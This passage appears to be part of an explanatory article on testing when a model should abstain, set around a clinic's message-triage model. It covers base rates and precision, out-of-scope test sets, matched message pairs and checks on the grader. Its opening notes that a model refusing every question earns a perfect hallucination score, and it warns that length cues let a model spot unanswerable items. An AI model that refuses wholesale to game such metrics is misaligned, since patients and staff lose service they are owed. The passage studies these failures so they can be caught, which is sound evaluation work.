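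The strict scoring is sometimes unfair. For example, one invented term is "levamisole dermatitis", but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model could sensibly explain the phrase without making anything up. A more serious problem is that a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low hallucination rate may partly reflect general caution.

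### A test for the clinic

The clinic should first test the model on new messages in the order they arrive, keeping all of them, including those its annotators disagreed on. This gives realistic base rates, which strongly affect precision. Model B abstained correctly on 75% of the messages that called for it and wrongly on 5% of the rest. With 20% of messages calling for abstention, its precision was 79%. If only 2% did, the same rates would give a precision of 23%, and most of the messages the nurse read would be ones the model should have sorted itself.

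A natural sample contains few out-of-scope messages. With 80 of them, a recall of 75% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The clinic can collect several hundred more out-of-scope messages for a separate test set, then weight the results by how common each kind of message is in practice.

That second set should include types of message absent from the training data. If the abstention rows were all about bills, the test also needs job applications, complaints about parking and messages meant for another clinic. CLINC150's out-of-scope training and test requests came from the same collection, so a good score on it doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain on new types. The clinic should report recall separately for familiar and new types, because an average could hide a complete failure on the new ones.

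Matched pairs show whether the model is responding to the right detail. For example, "I've felt dizzy since this morning" could be paired with "I've felt dizzy since this morning and I've fainted twice", which is clearly urgent. The model passes a pair only if it abstains on the first message and answers the second correctly, so a model that always answers or always abstains scores zero.

Pairs made by deleting text, as in *AbstentionBench*, are flawed because the unanswerable message is always shorter, so a model could identify it by length. The word-counting check that Thakur and colleagues ran on their Minecraft questions would catch some cues of this kind. The clinic can also add irrelevant details to the vague message so that both messages are about the same length.

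The evaluation should run the whole test on the model before and after fine-tuning, using the same prompt both times, because the prompt alone produced most of Abstain-R1's apparent improvement on the Minecraft questions. It should also test a version fine-tuned only on the valid rows, to show how much the abstention rows add.

For a language model, the clinic should state several penalties, such as 1, 4 and 9, and check that the model answers fewer messages as the penalty rises. It should repeat this with a few wordings of the prompt, including one that asks for a short reply. A classifier doesn't take the penalty as input, so the clinic would vary its threshold instead and plot the risk–coverage curve. In both cases the score should be above zero, because sending every message to the nurse would score zero.

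Finally, testers need to check the grader that decides whether a reply counts as an abstention. A classifier's "abstain" output needs no interpretation, but a chat model can decline in many ways. Moon compared two graders against hand-checked labels for 240 replies. A language model matched 97.1% of the labels, and a program that looked for set phrases matched 83.8%. More than a third of the abstentions had no such phrase in the first sentence, and switching to the program changed the outcome of two of the study's main hypothesis tests.

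The clinic could label a few hundred replies by hand, without showing the labellers which model wrote them, and use the labels to measure the grader's mistakes separately for answers and abstentions. The grader shouldn't see whether the message called for abstention. It should record what kind of abstention the model gave. The grading prompt in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) separates replies that call a question unanswerable from other abstentions. The clinic would need at least one more category, for replies that ask the patient a question, and a nurse would need to judge whether it was the right question.
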